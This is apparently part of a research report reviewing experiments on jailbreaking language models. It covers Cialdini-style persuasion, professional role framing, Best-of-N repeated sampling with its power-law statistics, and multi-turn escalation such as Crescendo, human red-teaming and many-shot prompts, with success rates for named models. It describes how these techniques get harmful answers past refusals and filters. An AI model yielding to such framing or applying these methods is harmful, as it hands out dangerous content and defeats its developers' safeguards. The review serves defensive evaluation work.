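A jailbreak prompt of several hundred words changes many things at once. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested smaller changes based on seven principles of human persuasion identified by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors. A prompt might invoke an expert, offer praise or a favour, mention a deadline, claim that others do the same, appeal to a shared identity, or come after the model had agreed to a smaller request. For each principle, the researchers wrote a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out or neutralised it.

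Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 1.0. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. They randomly assigned the request, the persuasion principle and the persuasion or control version, and ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations. A language model judged whether each answer complied, after the researchers had checked a smaller sample by hand. Compliance averaged 33.3% in the control conversations and 72.0% with persuasion.

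The random assignment and matched controls justify a causal conclusion about these prompts, but they give weaker support for a conclusion about persuasion in general. Repeating the same prompt 1,000 times measures its effect precisely but does not show how another wording of the same principle would perform. For that question, the experiment has a sample of 14 prompt pairs, despite its thousands of conversations. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28.

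Neither request was very dangerous, and the judge recorded whether the model complied but did not check whether the chemistry was right. The experiment therefore shows how easily wording shifted a refusal, but it doesn't establish whether the same changes would get a model to give instructions that its developer guards more closely.

### The same principles on newer models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. GAO also tested Gemini 3 Flash. This time every request was about synthesizing one of six regulated substances. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% to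 51.3%.

The table compares these results with those for the drug request in the 2025 experiment.

| Principle | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4.7% | 95.2% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 0.7% | 100.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 99.9% | 99.6% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 85.4% | 92.3% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 47.9% | 77.0% | 54% | 63% |
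| Social proof | 1.0% | 17.5% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 29.6% | 54.2% | 23% | 45% |
| All | 38.5% | 76.5% | 35.3% | 51.3% |

The average effect on drug requests fell from 38 points to 16. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the newer reasoning models and partly to the easier insult request in the earlier study. The insult request explains little of the drop, because the 2025 effect was almost the same for insults (39 points) as for the drug. Newer models are probably harder to persuade, but the studies also used different wording, substances and scoring, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

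Commitment had the largest effect in 2026. It relies on an earlier exchange in the same conversation, so it is a short form of gradual escalation. The other six principles together raised compliance from about 34% to 46%, but a single change of framing could still have a large effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one steroid request 6% of the time when the person asking was a stranger and 66% when she was a relative.

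These figures may not hold for other requests or models. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, so wording could make a difference. The effect might be much smaller for a request that a model refuses almost every time. The three models are also the cheaper members of their families, and the companies' strongest models may respond differently.

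Even so, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Three companies trained these models separately, so an oddity in one company's training is unlikely to explain the effect.

### Does "persuasion" name a mechanism?

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they respond as people do without having human experience. They suggest that this starts with pretraining text, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and help relatives. A model trained to predict such text would learn that agreement tends to follow these cues. Human raters then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which could strengthen the habit. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because the researchers did not vary the training text or the raters' feedback. They say they do not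 know exactly why persuasion works.

The control columns in the table suggest that the principles' effects depend more on wording than they should if the principles worked on models as they do on people. In 2025, compliance with the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across control prompts, which were supposed to contain no persuasion. Incidental wording therefore made more difference than the average principle did. Praise could hardly increase compliance because the model already complied with its control prompt almost every time. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles for this reason, and in their additional 2025 tests only commitment was reliably near the top.

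The prompts may also have changed more than social pressure. Saying that a question is common in university courses appeals to what other people do, but it also implies that the answer is in textbooks. A request from a famous scientist carries authority, but it also suggests a legitimate purpose. Both prompts could therefore affect a model whose refusals depended only on the likely harm of answering. If so, some of the persuasion effect is an effect of role framing.

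It is safer to call the effect a pattern learned from human text than to call it a mechanism. The difference affects how developers train against it. If a model had a general tendency to defer to authority, training it to resist a few false experts might protect it against many others. But if it has learned many separate associations between wording and agreement, each new wording may need its own training examples. The 2026 study's claim that the weakness is "sociological, not technical" goes too far, since the social pattern would have to operate through the technical process that produces the answer.

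A model that begins to comply after a change of role may have stopped registering the request as harmful, or it may still register the harm but no longer refuse because of it. Researchers have to measure what happens inside the model to tell these explanations apart, because the attack success rate could be the same in both cases. The first problem would call for better recognition of disguised requests, and the second for a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing.

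### Role framing in 2026

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran the most controlled recent test of role framing on four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. They placed harmful requests from two standard test sets inside four professional settings, including academic analysis and military intelligence, without disguising the requests. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of requests without a professional setting, but only between 0% and 10.4% on average across the four settings.

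For three of the models, the plain requests came with a short default instruction that the role prompts lacked, so the role may not account for the whole drop. A response that doesn't refuse also isn't always harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues addressed both problems in a second experiment by keeping the default instruction constant and counting harmful answers separately. They split each prompt into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and format, then tested all eight combinations of including or omitting these parts.

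Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Each had a larger effect when the other was present. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by a further 12.4 points, so the character mattered less than the scenario and the detailed instructions. This fits the competing objectives explanation well, since models are trained to follow instructions like the closing ones. A developer who trains a model to resist suspicious characters may therefore leave it vulnerable to the more effective parts of the prompt. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) attributes a larger effect to the persona, based on measurements inside other models.

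There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. *SHAPE* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models as tutors that had to follow teaching rules. Role play was generally more effective at getting the models to break those rules than four other kinds of jailbreak, though psychological pressure was also a serious threat to several models. Breaking a tutoring rule is a much smaller failure than giving instructions for a weapon, and developers presumably put less effort into preventing it. Role play therefore still changes the behaviour of recent models, but this result does not give a success rate for dangerous requests.

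*ADVERSA* (2026) tested newer models with harmful requests, using another language model as the attacker, but ran only five conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of them, both in the first round. One request posed as graduate-level research and the other as a test of a network's capacity. The research framing also worked in the first round on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's failure rate runs from about 5% to 85%, so the study is too small to rank the models. It does show that claiming a professional purpose could still get harmful requests past leading models from early 2026 without a long conversation. None of these experiments covers the GPT-6 models that OpenAI mentioned in its reply to GAO.

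These results are compatible with real progress against older tricks. Anthropic had largely stopped popular role-play prompts from working on Claude by spring 2023, and OpenAI disabled most of the widely shared prompts on GPT-3.5 later that year. In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that stronger safeguards are pushing attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. Attackers would have little reason to switch if the prompts of 2023 still worked on the best-protected systems.

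Training a model to resist ordinary professional framing is harder than training it to reject a widely shared jailbreak prompt. The jailbreak prompt is a fixed text with few legitimate uses, so a developer loses little by teaching a model to reject it. But many people who say they are chemists, teachers or security researchers are telling the truth, and a model that distrusted them all would repeat Claude v1.3's mistake of refusing harmless requests because of how they were framed.

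## Experiments on repeated attempts

A chat model samples its answers, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse the next attempt. Role framing and persuasion raise the chance of an answer by changing the request. Repeating the same request doesn't change the chance on each attempt, but more attempts make it more likely that at least one gets an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the simplest version of repeated attempts by giving 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from 2023, without any jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When the model answered each request once, a judge that looked for specific and convincing content counted no successes. When it answered each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the share at about 42%. The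 single-attempt result was weak evidence of safety, since no successes in 50 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average success rate of almost 6% per attempt.

### Three test sets with the same average

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, this is about 63% after 100 attempts. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on k × p, so halving p only doubles the number of attempts a user needs for the same chance of success.

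But some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that p is zero for half of all requests and 2% for the other half. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts per request now succeed on only about 43% of requests, and more attempts can never raise that share above half. The table adds a third case, in which p varies continuously, with many requests close to zero and a few well above 1%. Each cell gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds.

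| How p varies across requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0% for half, 2% for half | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Continuous (Beta, a = 0.5, b = 49.5) | 1% | 8.8% | 43% | 78% | 93% |

The three cases look almost the same after ten attempts but very different after 1,000. When p varies between requests, applying the retry formula to the average p overstates the success rate, because further attempts on a request that has already succeeded don't raise the total.

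### Where the power law comes from

The third case uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The smaller a is for a given b, the more requests have a p close to zero. To find the share of requests that the model still refuses after k attempts, average (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k fail, over this density:

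S(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

The integral is easy because the extra factor only raises the power of (1 − p), which leaves another Beta function. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions, the result is

S(k) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

For large k, the second bracket approaches k^(−a), so the share still refused roughly follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share by 10^a. With a = 0.5, this factor is about 3.2, so the share in the table falls from 22% after 1,000 attempts to 7% after 10,000.

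A less formal argument gives the same result. After k attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^a, so setting x = 1/k gives a share proportional to k^(−a).

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses an apparent contradiction. On any single request, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law, yet earlier experiments had found power laws in the average over many requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. The Beta distribution and some others meet this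 condition. A small group of very hard requests can therefore make the average fall more slowly, even though the chance of failure on each of them falls exponentially.

They found the same pattern when Pythia, a family of open language models, made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so the pattern is not specific to refusals. They also suspect that benchmark designers help create it by choosing problems of varied difficulty. The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the test set, and a developer could change it by adding or removing hard requests without changing the model.

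### Best-of-N in 2024

Schaeffer and colleagues analysed jailbreak data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Hughes, Price and colleagues sent each request repeatedly, with small random changes to the text, until an answer counted as harmful or the number of attempts reached 10,000. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and tested models that companies have since replaced, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

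Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful information on 0.6% of requests when each was asked once in plain form. When the text was varied across repeated attempts, it did so on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, compared with 89% for GPT-4o. Human reviewers checked every answer that the automated judge flagged, but they counted partial information as a success.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the equation −log(R) = cN^(−d), where R is the share of requests that succeeded within N attempts and c and d are constants for each model. The two rates for Claude imply that d is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved −log(R). When R is close to 100%, −log(R) almost equals the share of requests still refused, and the equation matches the Beta result. At lower rates the two quantities differ, so a curve that fits one well may not fit the other.

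A power law fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates. The failure rate of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to this model succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average decline.

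### Newer models and a disputed law

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same 159 requests, three automated ways of varying them and two judges. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate per request on GPT-4.1 mini ranged from 72% to almost 100%, depending on the method and the judge. One method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts would have been wrong for an attacker who keeps trying.

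They mainly aimed to forecast these rates from only 100 attempts per request. The obvious method, estimating p separately for each request and applying the retry formula, missed the true rate by 12.0 percentage points on average and never overshot it. A request that fails 100 times in a row gets an estimated p of zero, and therefore a forecast of zero, although its real p might be 0.5%.

Feng and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to all the requests together and extended the observed rate with

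R(N) = 1 − [1 − R(100)] × (100/N)^a

For example, if 70% of requests had succeeded after 100 attempts and *a* were 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be about 91%. The average error fell to 1.7 points. The paper states in one passage that a small *a* means risk grows quickly with more attempts, but its formula implies the opposite, because a small *a* leaves more very hard requests, which slow the rise.

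In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 requests, with as many as 10,000 variations of each. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred, instead of settling at a fixed value. Biroli proposes instead that the difficulty of requests, measured as −log(p), roughly follows a bell curve. Such a curve contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the share still refused eventually falls faster than any fixed power law.

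Biroli fitted the bell-curve and Beta models to 100 variations for two Qwen models and extrapolated. The bell-curve forecast of the share still refused was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and nearly 2 for the Beta model. This also fits a 2024 finding by Hughes and colleagues that a fixed power law underestimated the highest success rates. However, Biroli tested small models, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a chatbot user cannot do.

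In a finite test set, once only the hardest request remains, the curve for the whole set becomes that request's exponential decline. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported earlier in 2026 that the power law changes to an exponential, but Biroli thinks a finite list of requests can produce this change by itself. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the hardest request began to determine the curve after about 100 attempts under a lenient judge and after more than 10,000 under a strict one.

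The dispute matters most for forecasts far beyond the data. Both models imply that the success rate keeps rising with more attempts, and that how it rises in the long run depends on requests whose p is too small to measure in an ordinary test. Neither model can show that p is exactly zero for any request.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows that success rates per attempt and per request can still differ widely on a recent model. Its testers used Shade, an automated attacker that searches for a working approach. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but with persistent searching Shade could succeed in most scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content, and in fewer than half of those involving biological and chemical requests. Because Shade searches instead of just repeating the same attempt, these results don't test the retry formula.

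### When another attempt is not a new draw

All of these calculations assume that the attempts on a given request are independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that an attempt counts as new only if something random changes the prompt or the response of the model and its safeguards. If a service returned the same reply 100 times, the tester would have made only one attempt. As a quick check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main tests, the result was typically between 97% and 100%. A high figure rules out duplicates but does not prove independence, since a model can refuse for the same reason in a hundred different wordings.

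In 2024 experiments with 500 attempts, Hughes and colleagues reached success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high when they varied a request's text as when they repeated it unchanged, depending on the model. When they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. Variations differed in how likely they were to produce a harmful answer, and success usually required both a favourable variation and luck in the random sampling of the model's answer.

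A developer cannot solve the problem by making the model less random. At temperature 0, the success rate with varied text fell by less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it remained substantial. The order in which requests succeeded was similar across most pairs of models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. A request that fails hundreds of times on one model is therefore likely to be among the harder ones on another.

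Sampling procedures can also make attempts less independent. Hughes and colleagues sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped after a success. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that calling these attempts independent was "not fully correct", but they think this has little effect on their argument.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A person who learns from each refusal may raise p over the series, so the formula would understate the success rate. A suspension lowers the success rate by ending the series. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and each failure a 4% chance of suspension, only about one series in five would succeed.

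*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends that testers choose the number of attempts in advance and report both the result of each attempt and the cumulative result. A tester who picks the stopping point afterwards can make the same model look robust or fragile.

### Judge errors grow with the number of attempts

False successes accumulate by the same formula as real ones, with the judge's false-positive rate in place of p. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a 1% rate would make a completely safe model appear to fail on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each.

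In the experiment with Llama 2, a trained classifier counted at least one success on 80% of the requests after 100 attempts, while a judge that checked for useful content counted one on 50%. The rate was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but some of these answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Biroli measured the judges' errors by having people label 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. The lenient judge, Granite Guardian, had flagged 4.4% of all answers, but only 14% of its flags were right. This implies a false alarm on about 3.8% of answers. If the errors were independent, almost every request would have a false success within 100 attempts. HarmBench's own judge flagged 0.3% of answers, and about 79% of its flags were right, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. On the same assumption, only about 6% of requests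 would have a false success within 100 attempts, but nearly all would within 10,000.

The same audit suggests that judges can produce even more false negatives than false positives. Of the answers that both judges had passed, people considered 3% harmful (95% confidence interval 1% to 9%). If that rate holds for all the passed answers, the two judges missed several times as many harmful answers as the HarmBench judge correctly flagged.

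Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which removes false successes but cannot recover successes that were never flagged. If an experiment stops at the first flag and a person later overturns it, the request also counts as a failure even though it never received its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute an apparent plateau in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this problem. Readers could easily mistake the plateau for a limit on what repeated attempts can achieve.

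## Experiments on gradual escalation in one conversation

In gradual escalation, the model receives each new message together with all the earlier ones, whereas repeated attempts in fresh conversations lack that history. The model may then answer a request that it would refuse as an opening message.

### Why earlier turns matter

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's response at turn t as

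rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the model, qₜ is the user's latest message and Hₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning every earlier message and response. The weights stay the same throughout the conversation. Only the history changes, and the model has written much of it.

Earlier messages in a conversation can weaken a refusal in two ways. They can carry part of the request's meaning, so that the latest message looks harmless to a filter that reads nothing else. They can also make the model more likely to answer an explicit request, because a model trained to predict text tends to continue in the manner of the text it has been given, including a series of helpful answers on the same subject. The commitment effect that Meincke and colleagues measured is an example of this second effect in a shorter conversation.

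Refusal training may not prepare a model for conversations that escalate gradually. Developers often train on short, single-turn conversations, according to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Training on an example that opens with a harmful request makes the model more likely to refuse that request at the start of a conversation, but does not guarantee that it will refuse the same request after six friendly exchanges. This is the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, except that the conversation history is unfamiliar rather than the encoding.

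### Microsoft's Crescendo study

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, April 2024) reports the best-known experiment on gradual escalation. Companies have since replaced the models it tested. The method, which the paper named Crescendo, starts with a harmless question on the general topic and moves towards the forbidden content in small steps that build on the model's own answers.

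The researchers first tried gradual escalation by hand on ten tasks and seven systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, with up to four attempts per task. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations, although in two a filter on the product caught the output. Only two of the ten tasks asked how to make something dangerous. The others included opinion articles, profanity and scenes from stories, which many people would consider much less harmful.

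The researchers then automated Crescendo, using GPT-4 to write the messages. They tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with ten runs per request and up to ten rounds of conversation per run. GPT-4 also judged the responses, a second GPT-4 judge reviewed the first one's reasoning, and the researchers read the highest-scoring answers themselves. A run counted as a success if any response in it was judged successful. The table compares Crescendo with four other automated methods, two of which use a single prompt.

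| Method | Form | GPT-4, per run | GPT-4, per request | Gemini Pro, per run | Gemini Pro, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | single prompt | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | single prompt | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | conversation | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | conversation | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |
| Crescendo | conversation | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |

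The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as 29% to 61%, which is the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. The gap itself, shown in the paper's table, is 16 to 34 percentage points. Counted by request, Crescendo succeeded on GPT-4 for six more of the 50 requests than the better single-prompt method. The other two conversational methods had lower success rates per run on GPT-4 than either single-prompt method, so using a conversation did not by itself give an attacker an advantage.

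Russinovich and colleagues also tested directly whether earlier turns matter. They used Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, so that they could read the probability of each possible next token. Their example was a three-message conversation that ended in a request for profanity. They treated the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" as the chance of compliance. This probability was 99.9% with both earlier exchanges and 17.3% without the first exchange. But when the final message stated the request outright, it was below 1% even with the full history.

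In a further test, the researchers restored the model's previous answer one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance rose with the amount of text restored, and it still reached 100% after they deleted the most influential sentence. The effect therefore seems to come from the answer as a whole. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from one mild conversation with one model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to its content.

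Resistance to single prompts did not carry over to these conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a Llama model with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal activity. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still got past them, which led the researchers to look for changes in the model's internal representations. Because the automated scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgments of success, the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm the result.

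### Scale AI's human jailbreaks

Russinovich and colleagues used software to write most of their conversations. Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, instead hired people, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. These attackers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours listed in HarmBench from four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence.

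One person had 30 minutes to jailbreak the model. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for the final check. For comparison, they ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three defences with public weights and counted a behaviour as obtained if any of the six worked. The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate, depending on the defence.

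On the fourth defence, a commercial product called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but on a different test. Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

The experiment shows that low success rates for automated attacks gave false reassurance about what skilled people could do. It is weaker evidence that using several turns made the difference, because the human attackers also differed from the software in skill, number of tries, choice of temperature settings and freedom to change approach. Some of the automated attacks had the advantage of access to the model's weights, which the people lacked. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

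About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The people attacking the models had no limit on turns, so this figure doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded with one message. Li and colleagues suggest restricting attackers to one message in future research.

"LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet" includes a public dataset of 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, with sensitive material and all of the models' answers removed. The dataset leaves out failed attempts, so researchers can't calculate a success rate from it, but they can replay the prompts on newer models.

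Li and colleagues also tested a defence meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model. On the test's 43 questions, human attackers had a success rate 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined. The human attackers found this test harder than the others. Most had no technical background in biosecurity, and the researchers suspected that recovering very technical information may require some expertise. If so, escalation helps novices obtain such information less than the general success rates suggest.

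### Removing the history

A cleaner test sends the same final message with and without the conversation leading up to it. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did this with 1,000 scripted conversations about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. GPT-5 wrote the scripts, each with five user messages. The model being tested received either all five messages in order or only the last one.

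The final messages about illegal activities already gave a professional reason for asking, so both conditions included role framing and it cannot explain the difference between them. A Gemini model judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 98.0% of a validation sample. The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded.

| Model | Illegal activities, last message only | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, last message only | Offensive content, with history |
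|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, conversation history raised the success rate by 32 to 33 percentage points on GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and by 15 points on GPT-5. It made almost no difference in absolute terms on Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. For offensive content, it lowered the success rate on GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, so longer conversations don't always weaken refusals. Earlier messages may sometimes make the purpose of the last one clearer.

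The GPT-4o Mini result is the strongest evidence in the study that conversation history can matter. The model refused nearly every explicit request about illegal activities when the request was sent alone, but answered a third of the same requests after four earlier exchanges. Llama 2, by contrast, refused an outright request for profanity despite the full history. How well escalation works when the final message is explicit evidently depends on the model and the request.

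The evidence for a difference between companies is weaker. Kumarappan and Mujoo had tuned their scripts for effectiveness, but a fixed script cannot adjust when a model resists, so a model that does well in this test can still fail against an attacker who adapts after each reply. The study also covers just one Claude model and one Gemini model, so the difference should not be attributed to whole model families.

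Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a safety system could recheck the final message without the earlier conversation. This might work well against their scripts, where the last message is explicit. It would miss a conversation whose last message refers back to earlier text, because that message may look harmless on its own.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A user can also invent a conversation history. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, a single prompt contains many examples of harmful questions being answered, followed by the question the user wants answered. According to a summary by Russinovich and colleagues, the attack needed more than 100 examples to work effectively.

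The method relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request, while each example in the prompt makes it more likely to answer. If a few examples have little effect and a hundred have a large one, then fine-tuning has only set a tendency that enough text in the input can outweigh.

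Many-shot jailbreaking also depends on how much text a model can accept. When Russinovich and colleagues tried to run it with 128 examples, the prompts came to about 33,000 tokens, far above the 8,000-token limit of the standard version of GPT-4. They used a version with a larger limit and cut the examples to 100. The success rates in the Crescendo table come from this adaptation, which also drew its examples from a different source, so they are a poor measure of the original attack. Larger limits still let users submit a kind of input that earlier models could not have processed.

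Gradual escalation uses far less text than many-shot prompting and is less conspicuous. A many-shot prompt is full of openly harmful questions that a safeguard classifier could recognise. In an escalating conversation, each message can be innocuous, and the model itself wrote the answers.

### More attempts or a different conversation?

Many of these results have a simpler explanation: a conversation with ten turns gives the user ten chances to receive a forbidden answer, while a single prompt gives one. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines this objection by comparing conversations with single requests that an attacker resamples. Kumarappan and Mujoo credit that work with raising the question of whether conversation history is necessary.

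*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. It attributes the gap to gradual steering and to a weakening of the model's defences over the conversation, but repeated attempts alone could produce a similar gap. If every request had a 35% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, 88% of requests would succeed at least once. Real requests vary in difficulty, which would lower that figure, so repeated attempts may not explain the whole gap. The two reported rates are not enough to determine how much they explain.

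Sampling noise can also be mistaken for an effect of using multiple turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same attacks, but ran each prompt only once. The researchers acknowledge that chance could explain some cases where one version worked and the other failed. They think it unlikely to explain all of them, since for several models the differences clearly favored one version.

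In some attacks labelled as multi-turn, the later turns hardly contribute. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacking model to use persuasion over up to five turns. Across four target models, the median success came on the first turn, and the average was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns. Escalation may still be useful, since the training rewarded early success, but a high success rate over five turns may be weak evidence about the effect of a long conversation.

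The test by Kumarappan and Mujoo largely avoids the problem because it compares the same final message with and without the conversation history. Applying the retry formula to the average success rate also gives an estimate of the minimum number of separate attempts at the final message needed to match the conversation. For illegal activities, the minimum is two attempts on GPT-5 and three on GPT-4o, fewer than the five messages in the script. For GPT-4o Mini, it is 59.

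Resampling could therefore in principle explain an advantage as large as the one on GPT-5, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o Mini. Whether the advantage comes from resampling or from the conversation history probably depends on the model. Asking again may be as effective as a careful conversation when a model already answers a quarter of the requests, but if it refuses almost all of them, the history can elicit answers that a few more attempts would not.

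A fair comparison of gradual escalation with repeated resending would use the same requests and judge for both and allow the same number of replies from the model. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends that studies state whether an attacker has access to conversation history, because this can change what a success rate measures. Even with equal numbers of replies, an attacker who resends one request learns only whether it worked, which is less than an attacker learns from each reply in a conversation. The attacker who resends should therefore be allowed to reword the request after each refusal.

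### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn methods on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. They first ran each method with the settings and judge from its original paper and allowed up to 50 interactions. They then limited all five to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. In the strictest version, an answer also had to satisfy three judges. The table gives the success rate per request for two of the four models they tested.

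| Method | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, equal budget | GPT-4o, equal budget, three judges | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, equal budget | GPT-5, equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
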